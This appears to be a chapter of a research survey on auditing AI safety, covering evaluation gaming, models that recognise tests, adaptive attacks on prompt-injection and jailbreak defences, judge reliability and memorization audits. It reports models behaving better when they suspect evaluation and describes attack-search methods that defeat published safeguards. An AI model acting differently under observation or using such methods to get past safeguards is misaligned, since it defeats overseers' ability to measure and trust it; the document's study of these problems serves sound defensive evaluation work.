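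Volkswagen's diesel emissions software is the best-known case of a company preparing for an expected test. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory while cars ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The software detected this procedure from steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the software, because the cars met the limit there.

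A company that serves an AI model over the internet could do something similar with less effort, by sending requests from an auditor's account to a more cautious version of the model or adding a filter for prompts that resemble a public battery. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) coined the term "fairwashing" for a related trick. They showed that a company with a biased decision model can search for a simple set of rules that closely imitates the model but looks fairer, and present those rules as its explanation.

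The damage depends on how well the company can tell an auditor's queries from everyone else's. Suppose its system misbehaves at rate $r$ when it is off guard, and behaves well on every query that it flags as an audit. It flags a share $d$ of the audit queries and, by mistake, a share $f$ of ordinary ones. If flagging does not depend on how dangerous a query is, the rates in the audit and in use are

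$$R_{\text{audit}} = r(1-d), \qquad R_{\text{use}} = r(1-f)$$

The true rate in use is therefore $(1-f)/(1-d)$ times the audited one. If the company flags 90% of audit queries ($d = 0.9$) and 5% of ordinary ones ($f = 0.05$), that factor is 9.5. The auditor has to multiply the limit from a clean result by this factor, much as she does when test prompts differ from real traffic. Sending more prompts does not shrink the factor.

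If an auditor draws her queries at random from real traffic and sends them from ordinary accounts, $d$ equals $f$ and the factor is 1. Secret, random queries therefore make the audit as reliable as an unbiased sample of the same size, but no more reliable, so a battery of ordinary size will still usually miss a rare harm.

Queries written to be harmful are harder to disguise because they look nothing like ordinary traffic. This is less of a problem if the claim under test is about attackers. A company that blocks every request resembling an attack will also block real attackers who send similar requests, which is what the auditor wanted. She only has to make sure the company cannot tell her requests from theirs, for instance by recognizing her account or prompts it has seen before.

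Keeping the queries secret during an audit also doesn't stop a company from changing its model afterwards. It could keep its answers to the audited queries and change the others. How much it can change depends on how flexible the model is. For example, a lender might approve everyone above some income between 0 and 100,000 euros. Ten queries that each halve the remaining range locate the threshold to within 100 euros, and the lender can't move it further than that without contradicting an earlier answer. If the model can fit any set of answers, the company could change the answer to every query outside the audit.

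Godinot and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* that if a platform's model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries, adaptive or otherwise, does better than random sampling at estimating properties such as whether two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Large language models are far closer to this case than to the lender's threshold, so an auditor who wants to estimate a rate should expect little protection from clever queries and should repeat random ones, unannounced, after release. The proof concerns averages, so it does not limit what an adaptive adversary can do when looking for a single input that defeats a safeguard.

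### When the model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection software on purpose, but a language model can learn to detect tests from text about AI testing or from training environments that resemble tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Both people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of a model working as an agent with tools than in chats.

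An AUC of 0.83 is well short of Volkswagen's performance. If the scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model that mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests will correctly identify about 38% of tests. This gives a factor of only 1.5 in the formula for a company on its guard. Newer models may well do better.

Those models had been asked to judge, but others say unprompted that they may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's system card described the model as often understanding when it was being tested. OpenAI uses the wider term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario, including how a grader will score the answer. OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but calls it a prerequisite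 for getting around monitoring or training-based safeguards.

The usual measurement is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found this in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. The later GPT-6 Astra mentioned it much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the news site Transformer reports. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed still more signs of suspecting a test, according to the system-card highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

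These percentages are hard to compare across models. A model that writes down less of its reasoning will mention tests less often even if it recognises just as many, and Astra writes down less than its predecessors did. The fall from 43% to 16% could therefore mean that Astra recognises fewer tests or only that it mentions fewer of them.

Recognition biases a test only if it changes behaviour. Let $u$ be the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not recognise the test, $v$ the rate when it does, and $d$ the share of tests it recognises. The test then measures

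$$R_{\text{test}} = d\,v + (1-d)\,u$$

If $v$ equals $u$, the result is unbiased even for a model that recognises every test. At the other extreme, a model might misbehave 10% of the time when unaware and never when aware. If it recognised 16% of tests, its measured rate would be 8.4%, and if it recognised 43%, the rate would be 5.7%. Recognition on that scale would distort a comparison between two models, but it could not reduce the measured rate of a common failure to zero. The rate would fall that far only if the model recognised nearly every test, and much of that recognition would have to be silent.

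Experiments provide evidence that $v$ and $u$ differ. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models engaged in less covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. The paper also reports that training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, though some of that fall may come from greater awareness of being evaluated.

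Apollo, as quoted by Transformer, said the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, because Astra recognised evaluations so often. If a badly behaved model would recognise the test and behave well, it would pass about as often as a well-behaved one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Models may recognise adaptive tests less often than fixed ones. A new prompt cannot match a benchmark the model saw in training. And if recognising a test makes a model behave well, a search that keeps only inputs on which the model misbehaves will tend to discard those it recognises as tests. But many cues do not depend on whether a prompt is old or new. An invented company with three employees and a suspiciously convenient password looks artificial whether an auditor stored it last year or a program has just written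 it. Adaptive testers also often target agents, the setting in which Needham and colleagues found recognition easiest. To settle the question, someone would have to compare how often models recognise stored prompts and adapted versions of the same prompts as tests.

### What a fixed set is still good for

Fixed batteries are still useful because they take few resources to run, other people can rerun them, and they are much better than fresh samples for detecting a change between two versions of a model.

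The statistical advantage comes from giving both versions the same prompts. Suppose an old version fails on 20 of 520 prompts and a new one on 32. If the two versions had answered different random samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and an auditor could reasonably shrug. But if they answered the same prompts, and the new version fails on the same 20 plus 12 others, then all 12 changes are for the worse. If a change in either direction were equally likely, twelve in a row the same way would happen about once in 2,000 audits. The prompts on which both versions agree contribute no noise. (As before, this assumes independent prompts.)

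A fixed benchmark caught a regression of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a benchmark of requests for help with evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused these requests even with the separate filters around the model switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the new model that rarely refused them with the filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. Every variant had always refused with all safeguards switched on, so ordinary users would not have run into the fault. But the early variant lacked one of two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, and a tester without the earlier results might not have known that previous models had it.

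The perfect score afterwards is weaker evidence than the earlier alarm because SecureBio had told the developer what was wrong, and either a general or a narrow repair would produce that score. To tell the two apart, a tester would need new requests with the same aim but different wording. She would also need harmless requests on related subjects to check whether the model now refuses everything that mentions screening.

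Contamination, manipulation and recognition usually make a model look better than it is, so a fixed battery is most informative when a model fails it. A new failure deserves attention even if the developer has known the battery for years.

### Keeping some prompts secret

The most direct fix is to keep the test prompts secret from the developer. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes 12,000 practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark and holds back another 12,000 for official tests. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does better on the public prompts has probably adapted to them.

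Audit prompts are hard to keep secret. An auditor who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer her prompts, and they stay secret only if the developer does not log them or does not read the logs. Running the model on the auditor's own machines avoids this, but few developers will hand over the weights. Each use of a hidden set may therefore make it slightly less useful.

Unpublished material is also scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of Bio-Probe, a test that asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. For this test, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the results can't have been in any public training data. But if a model got half of the 21 yes-or-no predictions right, the 95% interval would extend about 21 percentage points in each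 direction, too wide to separate most pairs of models. OpenAI also holds the set itself, so the set protects against accidental contamination but not against a developer who wants to look good.

Outsiders can't check whether a hidden set's prompts are sensible or its scoring is fair, and they can't run the prompts on a model that the holder never tested. When the holder replaces worn-out prompts, she has to run some models on both the old and new sets to keep scores comparable. Examination boards deal with the same problem by carrying some questions over from one year's paper to the next.

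### Drawing prompts from real traffic

Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because most of the text came from real users. They also reflect what people currently ask. OpenAI's replays of past ChatGPT conversations forecast some kinds of misbehaviour fairly well. The company also uses requests from its live products in its ordinary comparisons between models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and human red-teaming.

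That comparison is valid for the two models on those requests, but nobody outside the company can repeat it because the conversations are private. Another developer's users ask for different things, so a figure from its traffic would not be comparable. Even within one company, a change in the figure from year to year reflects changes in both the model and its users, unless the company freezes a sample and runs every version on it. A frozen sample can leak into training like any other fixed battery.

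### Growing new prompts from old ones

A fixed list also contains only the dangers its authors knew about when they wrote it. Wei, Chen and colleagues make this point in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). With the same budget, their adaptive search found 47 weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, while stored attack templates found 18 and human experts found 12.

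*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) turns old batteries into starting points for a search of this kind. The system has three roles, and a different language model can fill each one. A Challenger writes a test, the Target answers it and a Judge scores the answer. The Challenger can begin from a stored "seed" prompt, and it receives the results of earlier rounds. It is instructed to vary the setting, role, language and format, which discourages near-copies of whatever worked last time.

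The system also has to decide which category of risk to test next. For a category with $n$ tests and $f$ failures so far, it draws a random number

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1)$$

and it picks the category with the highest draw. A category with eight failures in ten tests gives draws that average 0.75. A category with no tests gives draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it still beats the first one a quarter of the time. The search therefore concentrates on known weaknesses without abandoning the rest.

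For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also sent the stored prompts unchanged. With Kimi K2.6 as the Target, the stored prompts produced failures in 0% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the Judge, while the adaptive runs did so in 8.1% to 77%. A developer who relied on the stored prompts alone would have missed most of the failures that the adaptive runs found.

The width of that second range shows that the method makes failure rates harder to compare. With the same Target and the same Judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro), the failure rate was 9.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tests and 77% when GPT-5.5 did. Across all 49 combinations of Challenger and Judge, the choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of Judge for 5.6%. A CART failure rate therefore partly measures the Challenger. Two rates are comparable only if the Challenger, Judge and budget were the same, and even then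 the two Targets will have faced different prompts.

Better attacks explain only part of the gap between adaptive and stored prompts. The search covers hallucination and excessive refusal as well as harmful help, and it shifts towards whatever fails. On some abilities, the adapted tests produced lower risk scores than the originals. Kimi's average for instruction following, for example, was 0.17 under CART and 0.52 under plain replay, on a scale that runs to 5. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that their rates describe what the search found, not how often failures occur in deployment.

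An auditor can partly restore comparability between models by freezing the prompts that a search finds and running them on every model. CART makes this easy because it records each prompt's source, the reply and the verdict. But the new battery will be unfair to a model if all the prompts came from a search against it, since the search kept the prompts that model failed on. It would be fairer to pool prompts from equally long searches against each model in the comparison, or to use prompts from a search against a model outside it.

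Saving prompts that once drew harmful replies can also make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a search keeps 100 prompts that each drew one harmful reply, and the model's true chance of a harmful reply to each is 20%. On the first rerun, about 80 of them will draw a safe reply. The auditor should therefore sample several new replies to each prompt before adding it to a regression battery, and record how often the model fails so that later versions can be compared with that rate.

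## How do safeguards that pass fixed tests fare against attackers who adapt?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups reported attacks on twelve published defences for language models. The designers of most of these defences had measured attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve by tuning known kinds of attack to each defence and running them with ample resources.

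The defences guard against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user. For example, a stranger might hide an instruction in an invoice that tells an AI agent paying the bill to send the money elsewhere.

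Three of the twelve defences add something to the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds wording that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check on whether untrusted text has changed the model's behaviour.

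### Before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office, travel and messaging tasks and reads text that an attacker may have altered. On 80 cases, they tried both the benchmark's own stored attack and an automated search that could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case. The table gives the success rate of the stored attack, followed by that of the search, for three underlying models. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

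| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
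| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise their results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as a rise in attack success from as little as 1% to above 95% when attackers adapt. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the stored attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stored attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a fixed test would have shown that the defence made little difference there. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for stored attacks, but an adaptive search reached 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with an attack success rate of 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

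On GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so its results could not distinguish the eight configurations. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defence and 47% with Spotlighting, a difference far too large to be chance in 80 cases. It succeeded in 81% of cases with Protect AI, but the difference between that and 75% could easily be chance.

For the other four defences, Nasr and colleagues followed the designers' test procedures. Two attacks on RPO succeeded 98% and 96% of the time on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. One attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. With Data Sentinel, the attacker could switch the model to a different task, which the model then did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

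Against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, a search with no information about the defence succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking program full information about how MELON works.

### How the attacks search

All the attacks use the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, but they carry out the steps differently. A gradient attack needs white-box access. It calculates which changes to the input should make the unwanted reply more likely, tries them and keeps the best. This works well on images but unreliably on text, where a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO.

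In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker is a language model. It proposes an input, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to make inputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new versions of some of them, without changing any weights. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, so the search can distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, which it couldn't do with a score that recorded only success or failure.

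An auditor who stops a reinforcement-learning attack early can get a misleading clean result. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker scored poorly at first because the defence caught its simple attempts immediately. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked and then improved quickly.

Human attackers follow the same steps by reading, guessing and rewriting. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions during each attempt, and they beat every challenge.

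### People and programs

The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a defence and an underlying model. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, and the contestants as a group needed fewer queries than the search.

This comparison is between up to 500 people and a single run of a search program. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. The gain would probably be smaller, since every run may fail in some scenarios, but Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

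The case for human testers is therefore that a large and varied group covers approaches that one program misses, not that a typical tester beats a good program. The program's search also depends on the model that writes its attempts, and models have improved a lot since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The contest's success rates per submission look very different. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3% of submissions succeeded, which a defender could quote as near-perfect protection even though contestants had beaten the challenge. Some of the rates even suggest that a defence helped the attackers. On the same model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The prize rules may explain part of this. They rewarded the shortest working attack, so people who had already won kept submitting shorter versions.

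### Two further comparisons

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with an inexpensive attacker. The attacker can't see which defence is running, only how many user requests each planted text has hijacked. Six times per target, a language model reads the scores of earlier attempts, guesses why some failed and writes a new one.

On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked the stored attack in all 389 cases, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Switching from the stored attack to the adaptive one raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. The effect depended heavily on the model. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 4.6% of cases.

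The attack's success also depended on what the user had asked for. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, such as a change to a particular address, and in 54% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, although there were only 24 cases of the second kind. A battery made up mostly of precise requests would understate the risk to users who delegate more.

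He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) compared stored and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the best stored attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences against stored attacks, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

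Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive attacks on only 40, and they chose those 40 from cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. Comparing defences on the same 40 cases avoids this problem. The table gives averages over five stored and six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B.

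| Defence | Stored attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign look equally good when tested on stored attacks. Under adaptive attacks, PIGuard gives no protection, while MetaSecAlign stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

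RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains the model to reason before each action about whether the action serves the user's request. A version trained only on stored attacks still failed 50% of the time against one adaptive attack. Training on varied, machine-written attacks cut the failure rate to 17.5%, and the full method cut it to 7.5%. These results are promising, but RETA's designers chose and ran the attacks themselves, as had the designers of thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

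### When the attack fails

Adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than stored ones. In Ma and colleagues' tests of an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stored attack succeeded in 50.4% of cases and the adaptive attack, AutoDojo, in 34.7%. With the Spotlighting defense, the rates were 54.5% and 36.2%. The AutoDojo figures alone would make both agents look safer than they are.

This happens because the benchmark's search starts from stored attacks but must return a new text, even if a stored one worked better. This rule isolates what adaptation adds, which Ma and colleagues wanted to measure. A real attacker would use whichever text worked, so they advise taking the better of the two results for each target. An auditor who wants to know what an attacker can achieve should include the stored attacks in the adaptive campaign.

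More information did not reliably help the attacker either. When Ma and colleagues added feedback to the search on why each attempt had failed, along with PIGuard's internal scores, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search focused on getting past the filter, and the texts it produced became worse at steering the agent.

Low attack success rates can also come from the underlying model. With no defence, the stored attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases (1 of 389), and AutoDojo succeeded in 1.8%. Without this baseline, a reader would credit any defence tested on the model with protection that the model already had. The PIGuard filter lowered the AutoDojo rate to 0.8%, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 70% to 47%.

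An attack's failure is hardest to interpret when the attack never gets started. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that cuts the success rate of stored attacks on one version of Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They also tried PISmith, a published reinforcement-learning attack, but the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence. Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts that scored well with attempts that scored badly, so an attacker whose attempts all score zero cannot learn from them.

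Dhouib and colleagues wrote that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of robustness, so they left their adaptive runs out of their results and limited their claims to stored attacks. They could have reported an adaptive success rate near zero, which many readers would have taken for a strong result.

The undefended Gemma model could serve as a positive control, since even stored attacks often break it. If PISmith, with the same settings, also scores zero against the undefended model, its failure against the defended one is no evidence that the defence works. The settings matter as much as the choice of attack. When Ma and colleagues ran PISmith with its full published training budget instead of a reduced one, it did substantially better against nearly every defence.

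### If attackers always win in the end

A sceptic might reply that an attacker with unlimited resources breaks every system. If so, testing against such an attacker can't rank systems, whereas a fixed battery at least gives them different scores.

Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on them are bound to fail in most of the benchmark's cases. Ma and colleagues tested one such defence, CaMeL. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, a second model reads the untrusted text but cannot act, and the system checks where each value in an action came from. Neither the stored attack nor AutoDojo succeeded in more than 1.8% of cases on any of five models. Rewording an attack does not help against CaMeL as long as its rules are correct, because they depend on where a value came from, not how the text reads.

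However, CaMeL cut the share of ordinary tasks that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 67% to 26%. Another defence, ROPE, tracks the origin of sensitive values less restrictively. On the same model, it held AutoDojo to a 4.4% success rate and reduced task completion by 7 percentage points. Some of the researchers behind AutoDojo also designed ROPE.

Adaptive attacks can also rank safeguards, despite the sceptic's objection. In He and colleagues' study, they revealed differences between PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign that stored attacks did not. The objection is reasonable when an attack breaks every system under test, or when the auditor needs to know how much harder a safeguard makes an attacker's work.

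### Measuring effort

An auditor can directly measure how hard a system is to break by recording attack success against budget. Let $F(b)$ be the chance that an attacker has broken the system after using a budget $b$, measured in queries, money or hours of expert work. An attack success rate is a single point on this curve. The curves for two systems can both end near 100% but differ greatly at smaller budgets.

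The MELON defence seems to have slowed attacks on GPT-5 Mini without making them much less successful. Nasr and colleagues' search broke 71% of cases with MELON and 75% without it, but when it succeeded, it needed a median of 110 queries with MELON and 58 without it. If the agent's operator suspends accounts after repeated suspicious activity, needing more queries could stop some attackers.

These medians can be misleading because they leave out the cases that the search never broke. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the reported median is 73.5 queries, but the search broke only 47% of cases within 800 queries, so the median over all cases is above 800. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they keep those patients in the analysis as survivors.

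The shape of the curve also shows whether a larger budget would have changed the result. AutoDojo's overall success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was 26.0% after two revisions, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Success on the banking and messaging tasks had levelled off by six revisions, but success on the travel tasks made most of its gain after that, even though the overall curve looks nearly level. An auditor who stopped at six would have underestimated the risk for agents doing travel tasks in particular.

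The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how much effort human experts need to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two of the models. A pass-or-fail test would not show this difference, because every system would fail.

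A simple model shows what a 40-fold rise could mean. Suppose an attacker's chance of success per hour is constant, and $m$ is the effort at which he has an even chance of having succeeded. Then

$$F(b) = 1 - 2^{-b/m}$$

An attacker who spends just enough time for an even chance against the weaker model has $b = m$. For the stronger model, $m$ is 40 times as large, so the same effort gives a chance of $1 - 2^{-1/40}$, or about 1.7%. That would stop most casual misusers, but a well-funded group that can spend 40 times as long would still have an even chance.

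Attackers learn as they go, so their chance of success per hour changes over time. Experts who have already broken one model apply what they learned to the next, which makes the later model look weaker than it would if newcomers tested it. How much an hour of expert time contributes also changes as AI tools do more of the searching.

A larger problem is that the curve describes only the first discovery. Someone else may be able to copy a jailbreak in seconds even if a team took several days to find it. The protection that an audit measured as hours of effort then depends on whether finders publish their methods and how quickly the developer notices and blocks them. An auditor can measure the developer's response time by reporting a jailbreak and testing how long it and its close variants keep working.

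### Why success rates are hard to compare

Several teams tested PIGuard with adaptive attacks, which succeeded between 0.8% and 71% of the time. None of these rates measures PIGuard's true robustness, because the tests used different attackers and target models. Nasr and colleagues' attacker, which reached 71% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, had up to 800 queries for each case and saw the filter's confidence scores. Ma and colleagues' attacker had six revisions, saw only a count of successes, and had to find one text that worked across many user requests. It succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. He and colleagues' average of 33.8% comes from 40 vulnerable cases on a much smaller model.

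Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the quantities behind the two rates to be comparable. Each rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, the mix of goals the attacker pursues, and the attacker's resources and knowledge. The second, measurement validity, requires each test to accurately measure the probability it is supposed to measure. They liken violating the first condition to comparing one group's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate in a drug trial, a mismatch that no sample size can correct.

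Attack studies make this mistake when one reports the success of a single try and another the best of many. If the chance of success on request $i$ is $p_i$, the two rates are

$$\text{ASR}_1 = \text{mean}(p_i), \qquad \text{ASR}_k = \text{mean}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

Suppose one attack has a 10% chance of working on every request, and another always works on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Both score 10% on a single try. With 50 tries per request, the first scores 99.5% and the second still scores 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the conditions for this effect in an experiment with 100 harmful requests. When they made the model's choice of words more random, the average single-try rate hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the success probability varied much more from request to request.

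The scoring rule is another source of error. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The rest mostly adopted the definition implied by an existing dataset, classifier or judging prompt.

Wan and colleagues attacked two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with the gradient attack GCG, using the 520 AdvBench requests, and had eight automated judges score the same replies. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Two of the automated judges gave opposite rankings of the models' vulnerability. HarmBench's classifier, which missed many fake news stories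 and fake reviews, put the rates at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons, put them at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3.

Even with the same judge, the success rate can change depending on which scores count as a success. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

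Some comparisons hold even though judges are unreliable. All eight judges rated an attack that disables refusal inside the model 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG. The choice of judge can reverse a difference of a few points, but it could not produce a rise from 2% to 96%. The prompt-injection results also depend less on a judge's opinion, because AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. That check sometimes went wrong in the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals.

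Adaptive attacks require a more reliable judge than fixed prompts do, because a search keeps whatever scores highest and so tends to accumulate replies that the judge has wrongly scored high. While attacking StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker found that repeating a string many times earned a high score, because language models tend to echo repeated text. That score did not measure whether the defence worked.

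The risk is greatest when the same judge guides the search and grades the final result. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used automatic prompt-writing tools to make four models' answers as dangerous as possible. GPT-5.1 scored the answers from 0 to 1, both during the search and for the final results. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 8B and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers checked only 25 answers by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks. Rises this large probably reflect a real loss of safety, but some of the increase may come from answers that GPT-5.1 scored as more dangerous than they were. Rescoring the answers with a judge not used in the search could help estimate how much.

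## What have memorization audits shown about the choice of prompts?

Memorization audits test whether a model's weights encode particular training text. They avoid much of the uncertainty about scoring in jailbreak studies, because people can disagree about whether a reply is dangerous, but anyone with a copy of a book can check whether a chatbot has reproduced a page of it. What the weights encode is fixed before the audit starts, so if two procedures recover different amounts of text from the same model, the difference comes from how the auditors prompted it.

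### The standard test

Auditors usually test for memorization with a fixed battery of prompts. They take 100-token passages from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens of each (the prefix) and check whether it produces exactly the next 50 (the suffix). If it does, researchers call the passage discoverably extractable. Fifty tokens are roughly 25 to 40 words, and a model is very unlikely to match that many by luck unless the text is formulaic, such as a list of numbers. Most versions of the test use greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so one query per passage is enough.

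Greedy sampling can miss text that a model has memorized well. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The model got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy sampling chose a different token and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every later correct token first. When the model instead drew each token at random from its 40 most likely, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix.

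Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Let $p_z$ be the chance that one sampled answer matches the suffix exactly. It is the product of the chances of the individual tokens:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(z_{50+t} \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{49+t})$$

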